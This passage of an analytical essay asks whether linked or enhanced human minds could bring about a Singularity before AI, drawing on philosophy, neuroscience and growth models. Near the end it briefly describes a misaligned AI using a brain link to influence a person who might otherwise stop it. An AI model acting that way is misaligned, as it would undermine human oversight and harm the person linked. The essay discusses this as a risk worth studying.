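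Theories of consciousness differ on when linked brains would count as one mind. Giulio Tononi's *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) implies that cutting the corpus callosum replaces one conscious system with two, because each hemisphere is then more integrated than the pair. By the same reasoning, two linked people would remain two minds until the linked system became more integrated than either brain, and might then become one quite suddenly. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory does not require integration for experiences to belong to one mind. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) argues that even in healthy people the unity of the mind is only apparent.

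### Twins with connected brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from most of the senses to the cortex. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) summarises reports that each twin can describe what the other sees and tell where someone is touching the other's body. Krista reacts when Tatiana eats food that Krista dislikes. Each can apparently move some of the other's limbs. The twins also say they can talk silently to each other, but Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that tested this.

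If the reports are accurate, two brains can learn to use each other's signals, which is good evidence against a strong version of Bostrom's objection. But the twins' brains developed together from before birth, so their case is weak evidence about whether adults could learn to do the same.

The twins also show that a close connection need not produce one person, since they have different tastes and can disagree. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo calls such minds "networked", meaning that they remain separate but can share mental states directly. He reserves "combined" for minds that overlap or consist of one another. It is unclear whether the Hogans' connection makes them better at solving problems. Other cases might provide evidence, since about 30 per cent of twins joined at the head share brain tissue, according to a review cited in *Fetal MRI findings in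 conjoined twin pregnancies*.

### How far the technology has to go

Sotala and Valpola estimate that coalescence would take at least millions of connections, and perhaps as many as the corpus callosum has. A current implant has about 1,000 channels. Reaching a million would take log₂(1,000,000/1,000) ≈ 10 doublings, and reaching the corpus callosum's 200 million would take about 17.6.

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, a million channels are about 70 years away and 200 million about 123. Human implants have improved somewhat faster, from 96 electrodes in a trial published in 2006 to about 1,000 in Neuralink's first participant in 2024, which is a doubling every 5.3 years.

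| Doubling time | One million channels | 200 million channels |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years (recorded neurons, 1950s–2011) | about 70 years | about 123 years |
| 5.3 years (human implants, 2006–2024) | about 53 years | about 94 years |
| 2 years (hypothetical) | about 20 years | about 35 years |

The estimates depend heavily on the doubling time, which a new method or faster research could change. In 2021 researchers at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons at once in mice using a microscope instead of electrodes, which shows that progress does not have to come from adding electrodes one by one. They needed a window in the skull and a protein that glows when neurons are active, and the method can only record neurons, not stimulate them.

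BT's recovery probably doesn't bring coalescence much closer. Nobody has counted his remaining fibres, but if he kept a tenth of his original fibres, or about 20 million, the tenfold reduction would save only log₂10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, which is about 18 years at the rate for human implants. His fibres had also connected the right places since childhood, an advantage that no implant has.

The number of channels alone does not determine whether linked brains would count as one mind. The corpus callosum carries signals both ways, while most progress with electrodes has been in recording signals rather than sending them. An electrode that stimulates usually affects many neurons at once, so a million electrodes could not send a million precise signals. The arrangement of the connections matters too. *Parallel Wires* reports that the visual part of the corpus callosum keeps signals from the left and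 right sides of the visual field in separate streams. A link with enough channels but the wrong arrangement might deliver noise. Even with 200 million perfect connections, two people might not share any thoughts if their brains had not learned to use the signals.

### Whose thought a shared thought is

In *Mindmelding*, the philosopher William Hirstein (2008) proposes a more selective connection. He argues that the back of the cortex holds our conscious representations of the world, such as the sight of a red apple. Executive processes at the front use these representations to plan and decide, and also produce much of our sense of self. Bundles of fibres connect the two regions.

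Hirstein imagines two people, A and B, with these fibres cut in B and the front of B's brain connected to the back of A's. B would then directly experience what A sees. B might say, "What A calls red is actually green!" Hirstein thinks B would recognise the experience as A's, partly because A's executive processes would keep changing it and B would feel a lack of control. The two might have to take turns.

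If Hirstein is right, an experience can belong to two people, A and B, without making them one person. A's brain produces the experience, and both people use it. But he says B could not experience A's entire conscious state, including the executive processes, without becoming A. His view also depends on a clean division between the back and front of the brain, which many neuroscientists would dispute.

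Even without a link, people don't always recognise where their thoughts come from, and sometimes remember another person's idea as their own. One of Bekir's split-brain patients could not arrange blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then did the task easily with her left. Her speaking hemisphere apparently invented an explanation because it didn't know the real one.

Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested a similar confusion in language models. Two copies of the same model read different instructions about choosing a delivery service. The first copy's instructions put speed first and mentioned a surcharge, while the second's put reliability first and didn't mention one. Xu then let the second copy read the first one's key-value cache, an internal record of the text a model has processed.

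The second copy gave the correct surcharge every time, so it had received the information. But when asked which priority it had started with, it named its partner's in about 49 per cent of answers, as often as if it had chosen between the two at random. This happened with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the cache included the partner's name. Neither model made this mistake without the link.

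Xu had placed the partner's memory at the same positions as the receiver's own. Moving it in front of the receiver's memory reduced the mistake to 5 per cent in Qwen but only to 43 per cent in Llama. Even Qwen got no better at identifying its partner's priority, which it named correctly in 17 per cent of answers before the move and 13 per cent afterwards. When the partner sent an ordinary text message with its name attached, neither model claimed the partner's priority as its own.

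The models could not reliably detect the problem either. With a stronger link, Qwen reported in 96 per cent of answers that someone else's memory had been inserted. It reported the same in 94 per cent of answers when the inserted memory was a copy of its own.

Xu's experiment is weak evidence about brains. It used two small models and one artificial task, and nobody had trained the models to use the link. Brains would have months or years to learn, and they don't store memories at numbered positions in a text. But the experiment does show that a system can use another system's knowledge well without tracking whose it is. Linked people might sincerely mistake each other's thoughts for their own, so asking them whose thought they were having would not be enough. Researchers would have to give each person private information, as Xu did, and check who later claimed it.

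### Identity after a merger

Suppose Albert and Bob merge completely and the result remembers both lives. Sotala and Valpola call him Albob. On some philosophical views, a person continues wherever their memories and character continue, so Albob is both Albert and Bob. On other views, one person can't be identical to two, so Albob is somebody new, and Albert and Bob no longer exist.

Zohny and Savulescu think the speed of the merger may matter. If it happens gradually, each day's mind closely resembles the previous day's, and both people may survive in the result. A sudden merger might amount to the death of two people and the creation of a third. Even a gradual merger could change what the two people want, so their consent at the start might not cover the result.

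Partial mergers also raise practical questions. Sotala and Valpola ask whether Albob must honour a contract that Albert signed, and who is responsible if Albob signs one and then separates. Sebo argues that connected minds with different values owe each other the same respect as separate people, however close the connection. On that view, sharing a memory does not give the stronger member of a pair the right to overrule the weaker one.

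### Shared knowledge and separate attention

Two people who merge into one stream of thought can think about only one problem at a time, instead of the two they could consider separately. The merged mind would have to gain enough from its extra knowledge to make up for this.

A single mind could hold both people's knowledge and still miss useful connections. If the economist and the physicist each know 10,000 ideas, there are 100 million ways to pair an idea from one with an idea from the other. Considering every pair, at one per second without sleep, would take more than three years. Unconscious memory would have to find the promising pairs, as it does when one idea suddenly reminds you of another. The gain depends largely on how well that search works across two brains, which no experiment has tested.

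Split-brain research suggests that being unified does limit how much a mind can do at once. In 1989 Steven Luck and colleagues found that split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when its items were spread across both sides of the visual field, as if each hemisphere searched its own half. People with intact brains did not get this speedup. But a healthy mind can still do some things in parallel. When people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere tracks those on its own side, although the person is aware of the whole scene. A merged mind might likewise do a lot in parallel and still have only one focus of deliberate thought.

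Merging would also make two people's errors less independent, so they would be less able to catch each other's mistakes. Before merging, the physicist could check the economist's argument without already believing it. Afterwards, a mistaken idea that dominated attention in one brain would tend to dominate it in both. Vinge's pack minds avoid some of this problem by consulting other packs, and merged humans would also need outsiders to check their work.

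Sotala and Valpola's exocortex might offer a better arrangement, in which several streams of thought run at once without interfering and store everything they learn in a common memory. The economist and physicist could then work on different problems, as members of a research team do, but recall each other's knowledge as easily as their own. They would be one mind in terms of memory but several in terms of attention.

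Shared memory would still make the members' errors less independent. If the physicist misremembers a result and both members later recall that mistaken memory, they may take their agreement as confirmation. An exocortex could label each memory with its source, but the members' brains would have to use the label. Xu's models had the partner's name in the shared memory, and it hardly helped them.

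## Whether enhanced humans could start a Singularity without AI

If two people with a shared memory can solve problems that neither could solve alone, one of those problems might be how to build a better link. The next pair could use that link to design another. Self-amplification is a cycle of this kind, in which enhanced people design the next and better enhancement. For it to run away, four things have to be true:

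1. Links can make some people or groups better at research than anyone is without them.
2. Designing better links is research of that kind.
3. Each round of improvement brings a gain that is not much smaller than the last.
4. The rounds are short enough for many of them to happen.

The argument that enhanced humans could start a Singularity applies I. J. Good's reasoning about machines to people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge wrote that he saw no reason why greater-than-human intelligence would not go on to create still more intelligent beings, in less and less time, but he never set out the steps.

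### Engelbart's bootstrapping strategy

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had planned a modest version of the cycle thirty years earlier. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), he proposed to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems by improving their tools, methods and training together. He once tied a pencil to a brick, found that writing with it was slow and clumsy, and asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had a better pencil. He reasoned that if a worse tool would hold back everything people do with it, a better one might have equally wide effects.

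Engelbart wanted to augment computer programmers first, because his tools were mostly programs and better programmers would build the next ones faster. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, his "greatest epiphany" was that the developers should be the first serious users of whatever they built. He called this bootstrapping. In his 1999 talk *Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ and Aerospace Industry*, he described it as using each new capability to "improve the way we improve".

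Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three levels. In a hospital, the first is treating patients. The second is improving how it treats them, for instance by reorganising its wards. The third is getting better at making such improvements, for instance by learning to test a change on one ward before trying it on all of them. He thought organisations neglected this third level, where a gain makes every later improvement easier.

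Engelbart tried the strategy himself. By 1968 the members of his laboratory were writing, programming and keeping records on the system they were building, and he demonstrated it to an audience in San Francisco. The system had a mouse, linked documents and video calls with a shared screen. In the 1970s the laboratory lost its funding and many of its staff. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* says that later research and products fell "way short" of what he had described.

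It would be unfair to count this as a failed runaway, because the money ran out while there were still ideas to try. But nobody measured the most important number, which is how much better each version made its users at designing the next.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful statement of the general argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He started with three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as people; people or machines will soon extend it to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war or a lack of resources or interest, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

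Enhancement starts from people, so it doesn't require human-level AI first. It does need what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Having children is not extendible, because improving how people conceive does not make their children more intelligent. It is unclear whether brain links are extendible. Engineers know how to add channels to an implant, but there is little sign so far that more channels make anyone more intelligent.

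The step to AI++ relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought the increase might, if anything, be more than proportionate. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet his work led to the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance.

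Turing's example supports the idea that a small advantage can have large results. It is weaker support for runaway self-improvement, because Turing did not design a more capable successor to himself. Computers did make people better at designing computers, but that took decades and the work of many other people.

Chalmers also showed that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. It requires only an ability that helps people produce more of that same ability, and other valuable abilities that rise with it. For enhanced people, the self-improving ability might be skill at designing interfaces. Even a huge improvement in that skill would not produce a Singularity if no other abilities improved.

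Chalmers's later paper *The Singularity: A Reply* includes a parody that fits human enhancement better than it fits AI. A teacher in one of his audiences had asked about a "superteacher", someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". People have trained teachers for thousands of years without causing one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the brain would eventually shrink the gains. A link would avoid the second problem only if it raised those limits, and delivering information faster would not be enough to do that.

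### A model of repeated enhancement

Whether enhanced humans could start a Singularity depends heavily on the size and timing of the gains. If research ability starts at 1 and each round of enhancement raises it by 20 per cent, it reaches 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 after ten rounds. The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration, because no brain link has produced a measured gain in research ability, but it is close to the 18 per cent implied by scientists' own estimates of the time AI saves them.

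Now suppose that the first round takes ten years and that people who are 20 per cent better finish the next round in 1/1.2 of the time. The rounds last 10, 8.3, 6.9 years and so on, and the total for an endless series is

10 / (1 − 1/1.2) = 60 years.

The fifty-first round would take less than ten hours, and ability would pass every limit before year 60. Something would intervene before that happened. Vinge made no such claim, and he told critics that his Singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite.

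| Gain in each round | Length of each round | Ability after ten rounds | Years taken | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Falls as ability rises | 6.2 | 50 | Passes every limit by year 60 |
| 20% | Falls as ability rises, but never below five years | 6.2 | 61 | Grows by 3.7% a year |
| 20%, then nine-tenths of the previous gain | Falls as ability rises | 3.4 | 56 | Stops near 6.7 |
| 20%, then half of the previous gain | Falls as ability rises | 1.46 | 75 | Stops near 1.46 |

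The third row shows that growth can be limited even when each gain is "not much smaller than the last". If every gain is nine-tenths of the one before, ability never reaches seven times its starting value. For unlimited growth, the gains must shrink more slowly than by any fixed proportion, and even then growth may be very slow. If the percentage gain in each round is 20 divided by the number of the round (20, 10, 6.7, 5 and so on), ability has no ceiling, but it takes about 6,000 rounds to reach 6.2 times its starting value.

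A ceiling need not be low, however. A process that stopped at 6.7 times present ability might still transform science. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases converges. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out convergence. He agreed that his case might then depend largely on whether such generations would keep coming, but he needed only enough of them to reach superintelligence.

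With the five-year minimum, growth continues for ever but no longer speeds up. Ability doubles about every 19 years, and at year 60, when the unrestricted version passes every limit, it is only about five times what it was. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that predictions of an explosion in machine intelligence rest on implausible assumptions about growth. The published version of the paper requires such a prediction to include accelerating growth and a break in human history. Steady growth of 3.7 per cent a year fails at least the first requirement, although it would multiply research ability a hundredfold in about 130 years.

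### Getting the first gain

Nobody has shown that a brain link makes healthy people better at research, let alone better than the best unaided researchers. Current implants restore lost abilities, and experiments linking brains to each other have transmitted only fractions of a bit per second. The best case for an early gain comes from people using AI through a screen, which does little to show what could happen without AI.

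The gain may also need to reach some minimum before it noticeably speeds up progress. In an email debate collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that computers might have such a threshold, with primitive simulation tools adding almost nothing to the rate of progress and powerful ones adding a great deal. Vinge made a similar point about amplification, agreeing that it might be slow to develop but "explosive" once it happened. He ranked this scenario only joint third in likelihood, behind a very fast takeoff in networks of small devices and behind no Singularity at all.

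Undramatic progress so far is consistent with a threshold that enhancement must cross before a runaway begins, but it is equally consistent with no runaway being possible. There has to be some independent reason to think the threshold lies at a particular point. Working memory might provide one. If designing a better link involves more interacting parts than anyone can keep in mind, someone who could hold far more of them at once might see solutions that a larger team of ordinary engineers would miss. This is a reasonable guess, but no device exists to test it.

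Designing links also takes neuroscience, electronics, surgery, materials that survive in the brain, and a lot of work with animals and patients. A better memory would help with some of these tasks more than others.

### Whether good ideas get harder to find

Robin Hanson organised the 1998 debate because he thought Vinge's idea had escaped proper criticism. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed.

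Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, objected mainly to Vinge's timing. He wrote that most people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of their arrival and offered mainly an analogy with evolution. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up, and gave two reasons to doubt it. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much change in the rate of growth.

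Finney replied that the total power of computers was still tiny compared with that of human brains, so it was too early to expect an effect. Hanson granted that computers might come to dominate, but said that even then computing power would double perhaps every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had described a faster process. If researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the whole series takes four years. This is the 60-year calculation with different numbers. Hanson answered that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown for half a century without shortening the doubling time. He said that hiring twice as many the following year would not halve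 it, and asked whether anyone had figures.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about 21 or 22 times over that period, so each doubling needed roughly 14 per cent more research effort than the one before.

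The cycle runs away only if ability rises faster than difficulty. If a round raises ability by 20 per cent but makes the next round 14 per cent more work, each round takes 1.14/1.2 = 0.95 times as long as the last, and the cycle still runs away, in about 200 years instead of 60. If the next round is 20 per cent more work, every round takes ten years and growth is only exponential. If it is 30 per cent more work, the rounds keep getting longer.

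Chips are an unusually favourable example. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each time productivity doubles, sustaining the same growth rate takes about eight times as much research. Research has also become less productive in medicine, which is closer to brain implants. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

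Vinge himself had imagined a law of this kind. His "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" held that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold improvement would bring only about ten times the gain of a single doubling. He did not claim the law was true, but offered it as the explanation experts might give in 2050 if the Singularity had not arrived. If links obeyed such a law, steady gains in ability would require exponentially better devices.

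Yudkowsky had a fair answer to some of this. The statistics describe researchers whose minds stayed the same while their problems got harder. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how much intelligence has improved, so past rates are a poor guide. Hiring 18 times as many engineers also differs from making each one cleverer, because the extra engineers duplicate one another's work, and any number of them may miss an idea that one cleverer engineer would find.

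Recent mathematics gives this reply some support. In 2026, AI helped to solve problems that specialists had worked on for decades, several of them within months. Evidently there were still ideas to find, and a new kind of researcher could find them. But faster thinking should help research on brain enhancement less than it helps mathematics, because researchers must wait for patients to heal before they can check a result.

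### How long a round would take

Ten years is a realistic, perhaps optimistic, estimate for the first round. Surgeons in Melbourne implanted an early multichannel cochlear device in 1978, and American regulators approved it for adults in 1985. Neuralink began in 2016 and put its first implant in a person in January 2024. Nearly three years later, it still has no approval to sell one. These devices were for people with serious disabilities. Trials in healthy people would have to look for subtler harms to personality, judgement and memory, some of which might take years to appear.

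Greater intelligence can shorten only some of the work of developing better implants. Enhanced engineers could design an implant in weeks and predict many of its faults by simulation, but they couldn't make the tissue around an electrode heal faster just by being smarter. Users also need time to learn, perhaps years for an exocortex. If the best results come from implanting young children, as they do with cochlear implants, researchers would have to wait for the children to grow up. A gain of 20 per cent every 20 years would be less than 1 per cent a year.

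Software updates can make rounds of enhancement faster because they don't require replacing the implant. Neuralink's participants have already had large improvements without further surgery. If a new decoder could raise its user's research ability, a round might take a month. The hardware would limit these gains, because software cannot use signals the electrodes don't record or stimulate neurons they can't reach. Each new implant might plausibly bring a burst of quick gains, followed by a wait of several years for the next implant.

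Enhanced people might also accept risks that regulators would not, and run trials on themselves. That would shorten the five-year minimum without removing it. It would also increase the chance that a fault in one generation of enhancements would harm the people designing the next.

### Groups that grow

A linked group can improve by recruiting, which one person cannot do. Suppose a network of 1,000 researchers adds 20 per cent more members in every round. This requires no new invention, and the new members don't have to be cleverer than the old ones. After 50 rounds the network would include about 9 million people, roughly the number of full-time researchers that UNESCO counted worldwide in 2018. Further growth would require training more researchers, and after about 37 more rounds there would be nobody left in the world to recruit.

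Much of that growth would be illusory, because a chemist who joins the network was usually doing chemistry already. The world gains only what the link adds to her work. Larger groups also duplicate more work. If output rises with the square root of the number of members, a network 9,000 times larger produces only about 95 times as much.

Better links would help more by cutting the time members spend keeping up with one another. Halving that time could double both the best size for a team and the work it does. That is a far bigger gain than 20 per cent, and it doesn't shrink from one round to the next. Starting from a best size of 50, about 17 halvings would produce a team that included nearly all the world's researchers. Each researcher would then have less than a second a year for each of the others, so software would be doing almost all of the coordinating.

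Humanity has already been through something like the group version. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history, more people had produced more inventions, which fed more people. The population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size, so the population grew faster than exponentially. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve to the same pattern in 1960 and calculated, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

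That date passed three weeks ago, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2 per cent a year, then slowed, mainly because people chose to have fewer children, not because food or space had run out. Chalmers similarly thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be motivation, because the systems able to continue the process might not want to. Enhanced people would have many other things to do besides designing implants, and each further round would require another operation on someone already cleverer than everyone else.

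### Writing, printing and the internet

People have amplified their intelligence many times before. Writing, printing and the internet all made it easier to work things out and share the results, but none of them set off runaway growth in intelligence. Links between minds and machines might be another useful tool of the same kind.

One reply is that runaway progress has been under way all along. The gaps between major inventions were roughly 4,600 years from writing to Gutenberg's press, 390 from the press to the telegraph, 150 from the telegraph to the Web, and 30 from the Web to ChatGPT. However, it is easy to pick a list with shrinking gaps, since we remember more of the recent inventions than the ancient ones. Adding the alphabet, paper, postal services and the telephone would make the pattern much less regular.

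Damien Sullivan, another participant in Finney and colleagues, argued that language, money, writing and law had already produced superhuman minds in the form of companies. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, but Boeing can build one. He also objected to Yudkowsky's picture of "constant, unenhanced minds" designing computers. Engineers use each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably could not design modern chips without them. Sullivan saw no reason why this self-amplification should be explosive rather than merely exponential, and chips did improve at a fairly regular exponential rate for decades.

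Economic statistics mostly support his view. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, even as the telephone, the computer and the internet arrived. Productivity grew faster for about a decade from the mid-1990s, as businesses went online, and then slowed again. An invention that makes research cheaper should produce a one-time rise in output. It speeds up growth permanently only if it also brings the next such invention closer, by enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones are used up.

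Hanson later also argued that Chalmers's conclusion was hardly news, because ordinary progress would reach superintelligence anyway. His evidence was that scores on intelligence tests had been rising by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers answered that three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years. An average person would then match today's rarest geniuses, but would be nowhere near as far above us as we are above mice.

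The historical objection is convincing against the idea that any amplifier will start a runaway, but less so against a device that changes the brain itself. Writing let people store more thoughts but not think about more things at once, and later generations were born with the same kind of brain. A link that enlarged working memory would be new in that respect, so history provides little evidence about how far its effects might go, and no precedent to support the idea that it would start a runaway.

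### Whether it would stay without AI

Enhanced people who wanted more intelligence could design another implant and wait years for surgery, healing and trials, or they could work on AI, which needs none of these. Engineers can change a program and test it the same day, run a thousand copies, and undo a mistake. Anyone good enough to keep improving implants would probably make faster progress on AI. Chalmers similarly suspected that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's design may limit what can be added to it.

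The alternative is to keep adding technology to the brain until the technology does most of the thinking. Chalmers classed people with brain implants or other technological extensions as artificial in his argument, so such a person would count as AI+ if intelligent enough. That classification is partly a choice of words, but if removing the person would hardly affect the results, the runaway improvement is happening in the machine.

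Even the first link would need some AI, as today's speech implants do. The programs in those implants are far from human-level intelligence, so people could rely on them even if AI research failed in Vinge's sense. An exocortex good enough to share someone's reasoning might be possible only if that research succeeded.

Whether enhancement could succeed where AI had failed also depends on why AI failed. In Vinge's scenario for a world without a Singularity, hardware performance levels off because people cannot manage the complexity of designing it. He compared the result to the end of progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. Enhancement would matter most in this situation, since engineers who could handle more complexity might be able to improve hardware again. That would also remove the obstacle to AI, and machines would then complete the Singularity that enhanced humans had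 started.

Suppose instead that the physicist Roger Penrose is right and no computer can reproduce human thought. An exocortex that ran on ordinary computers could then take over memory and calculation, but never all of a person's thinking. Links between living brains would still be possible, because the thinking would take place in neurons. Linking brains is the only version that would never involve AI at any stage. It could produce groups far more capable than any today, but probably over generations, because it would depend on how many people were available and how fast their brains could heal and learn.

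## Whether this route could come before AI, and whether it would be safer

If the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is right, linked humans would have to become superintelligent soon to do so before AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

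Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. Most of the simple extrapolations the group tried point to 2027, and one points to mid-2028.

Such forecasts can change quickly. In February 2026 the same group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as it had expected, and pushed the likely arrival of human-level AI back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows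 AI down.

### How soon implants could be ready

Neuralink got permission for its first human study in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and for its pivotal trial three and a half years later. Participants in the new trial are expected to commit about 24 months, according to Unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批* (2026). American regulators can take 12 to 18 months after a company applies to sell a new kind of implant, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (NSCEB, 2026), a paper by the staff of a national commission on biotechnology. If the last volunteer joined at the end of 2027 and Neuralink waited for everyone's results before applying, a decision would come between late 2030 and mid-2031. The company hasn't said how many people it will recruit or how long the trial will last, so it might apply sooner.

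That approval would cover people severely paralysed by ALS. Enhancing healthy people would need a separate trial, and regulators would probably want at least as much follow-up. Neuralink's first study lasts 18 months for each participant, followed by five more years of monitoring, according to Mint's *Neuralink launches brain-computer interface trial for people with paralysis*. Durability is another problem, as NSCEB says many implants tend to fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or the battery wears out.

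Faster regulators would help only a little. China approved the first implanted BCI for commercial use in March 2026. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) reports that China's special procedure for innovative devices took an average of 180 days in 2024, compared with just over 300 days for the American equivalent at its best, a difference of about four months. The Chinese device is also a long way from one for sharing thoughts. It has eight sensors, which rest on the membrane around the brain, and it works with a robotic glove to help people with spinal injuries use a hand.

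The last two dates in this table assume that the number of channels in human implants keeps doubling about every 5.3 years.

| Event | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues |
| Neuralink implant on sale to Americans with ALS | About 2030 or 2031 |
| Human implant with 10,000 channels | About 2042 |
| Human implant with a million channels | About 2077 |

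If AI arrived at the end of 2031, implants would have to double their number of channels every six months from now to reach a million by then. To reach 10,000, they would have to double every 18 months, which is fast but not absurd. People would still have to learn to use the links, and the links would have to make them much better at thinking, which no experiment has shown.

Linked human minds are therefore likely to reach superintelligence before AI only if AI research stalls or governments stop it for decades. AI might speed up the work by helping to design implants, but an AI good enough to save decades of it would probably already be superintelligent.

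### Buying time to make people smarter

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They suggest using the time to make people smarter, so that enhanced people might work out how to build AI safely.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets out a similar plan in more detail. He argues that nobody alive can work out how to make advanced AI turn out well, and that doing so probably requires solving philosophical problems too hard for people today to solve in the time available. His goal is to have many people with abilities seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205. By his figures, about one person in a trillion is naturally that capable. Only about 117 billion people have ever lived, so there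 has probably never been such a person.

Benson-Tilsen dismisses brain-computer interfaces for this purpose as "weaksauce". Engineers don't know how to write a program that transforms neural signals in a way that would help someone think, so connecting a brain to a computer wouldn't help much. Connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue avoids this problem, because neurons organise themselves usefully when they connect.

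Benson-Tilsen first considers adding connections within a single brain. White matter, the long-distance wiring between brain areas, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but half of a human's. Since this wiring uses a lot of space and energy, it presumably matters a great deal to human thought. Metal wires or optical fibres could carry signals faster than nerve fibres, so an implant with millions of electrodes might link distant brain areas better. But he thinks this would need more than a million connections, and current implants provide fewer than 10,000. He also points out that electrodes kill more neurons than they record, which would not be safe on that scale, and that they don't carry the signals that neurons send back to each other across their natural connections.

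A link between two people might bring benefits with about a hundredth as many connections. Benson-Tilsen thinks that alone makes it worth trying, and that it will probably be feasible soon. It could carry more than speech does, with less delay, and might give each person access to things the other can't put into words. However, although he badly wants enhancement to work, he doubts that such a link would greatly improve their ability to solve philosophical problems.

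Benson-Tilsen believes in genetic engineering of embryos, which doesn't link minds to machines or to each other. It is also slow, since a child conceived today would turn five in 2032. He acknowledged the delay and thought there was probably enough time, but on current forecasts his plan needs a very long halt to AI development. A plan based on brain links would need an even longer halt, because researchers still don't know whether links make anyone smarter.

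### Keeping control in human hands

If people had time to enhance humans before AI arrived, they would still need a reason to think enhanced humans safer than AI. The simplest reason is that an enhanced person starts out with human goals, including concern for at least some other people. Engineers have to train an AI to have such goals, and then find out whether they succeeded.

Amplification might also let humans keep up with events. In his 2005 talk, Vinge compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, because it would give little warning and might start by accident. He said an innocent experiment, a marketing success or the climax of an arms race might trigger it. He was much more hopeful about a slower transition. Five years later, he added that humans and their early enhancements have the advantage of moving first, and so might influence what comes next.

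Elon Musk and Sam Altman have suggested that people merge with AI. Altman argued in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that two species are bound to come into conflict if both want something only one can have. He thought a merger was probably the best outcome available because it would put everyone on the same side. Swetlitz, Rai and Tong report in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy* that some of the billionaires interested in implants are betting the devices will become everyday consumer products, although only hundreds of people have received one so far.

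Merging is a seriously flawed safety plan because connecting two systems doesn't give them the same goals. An AI with harmful goals would gain a new way to influence a person who might otherwise have stopped it. If engineers can make an AI safe enough to connect to a brain, they have already solved most of the safety problem that merging was meant to solve.

Supporters could reply that the merger would be gradual. A person might start with a weak artificial extension, which would learn their values as it became more capable, so there would never be a separate and powerful AI to fear. This is the best version of the proposal, but it requires good implants to be available while AI is still weak, and AI is advancing much faster than implants.

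### The dangers of amplified people

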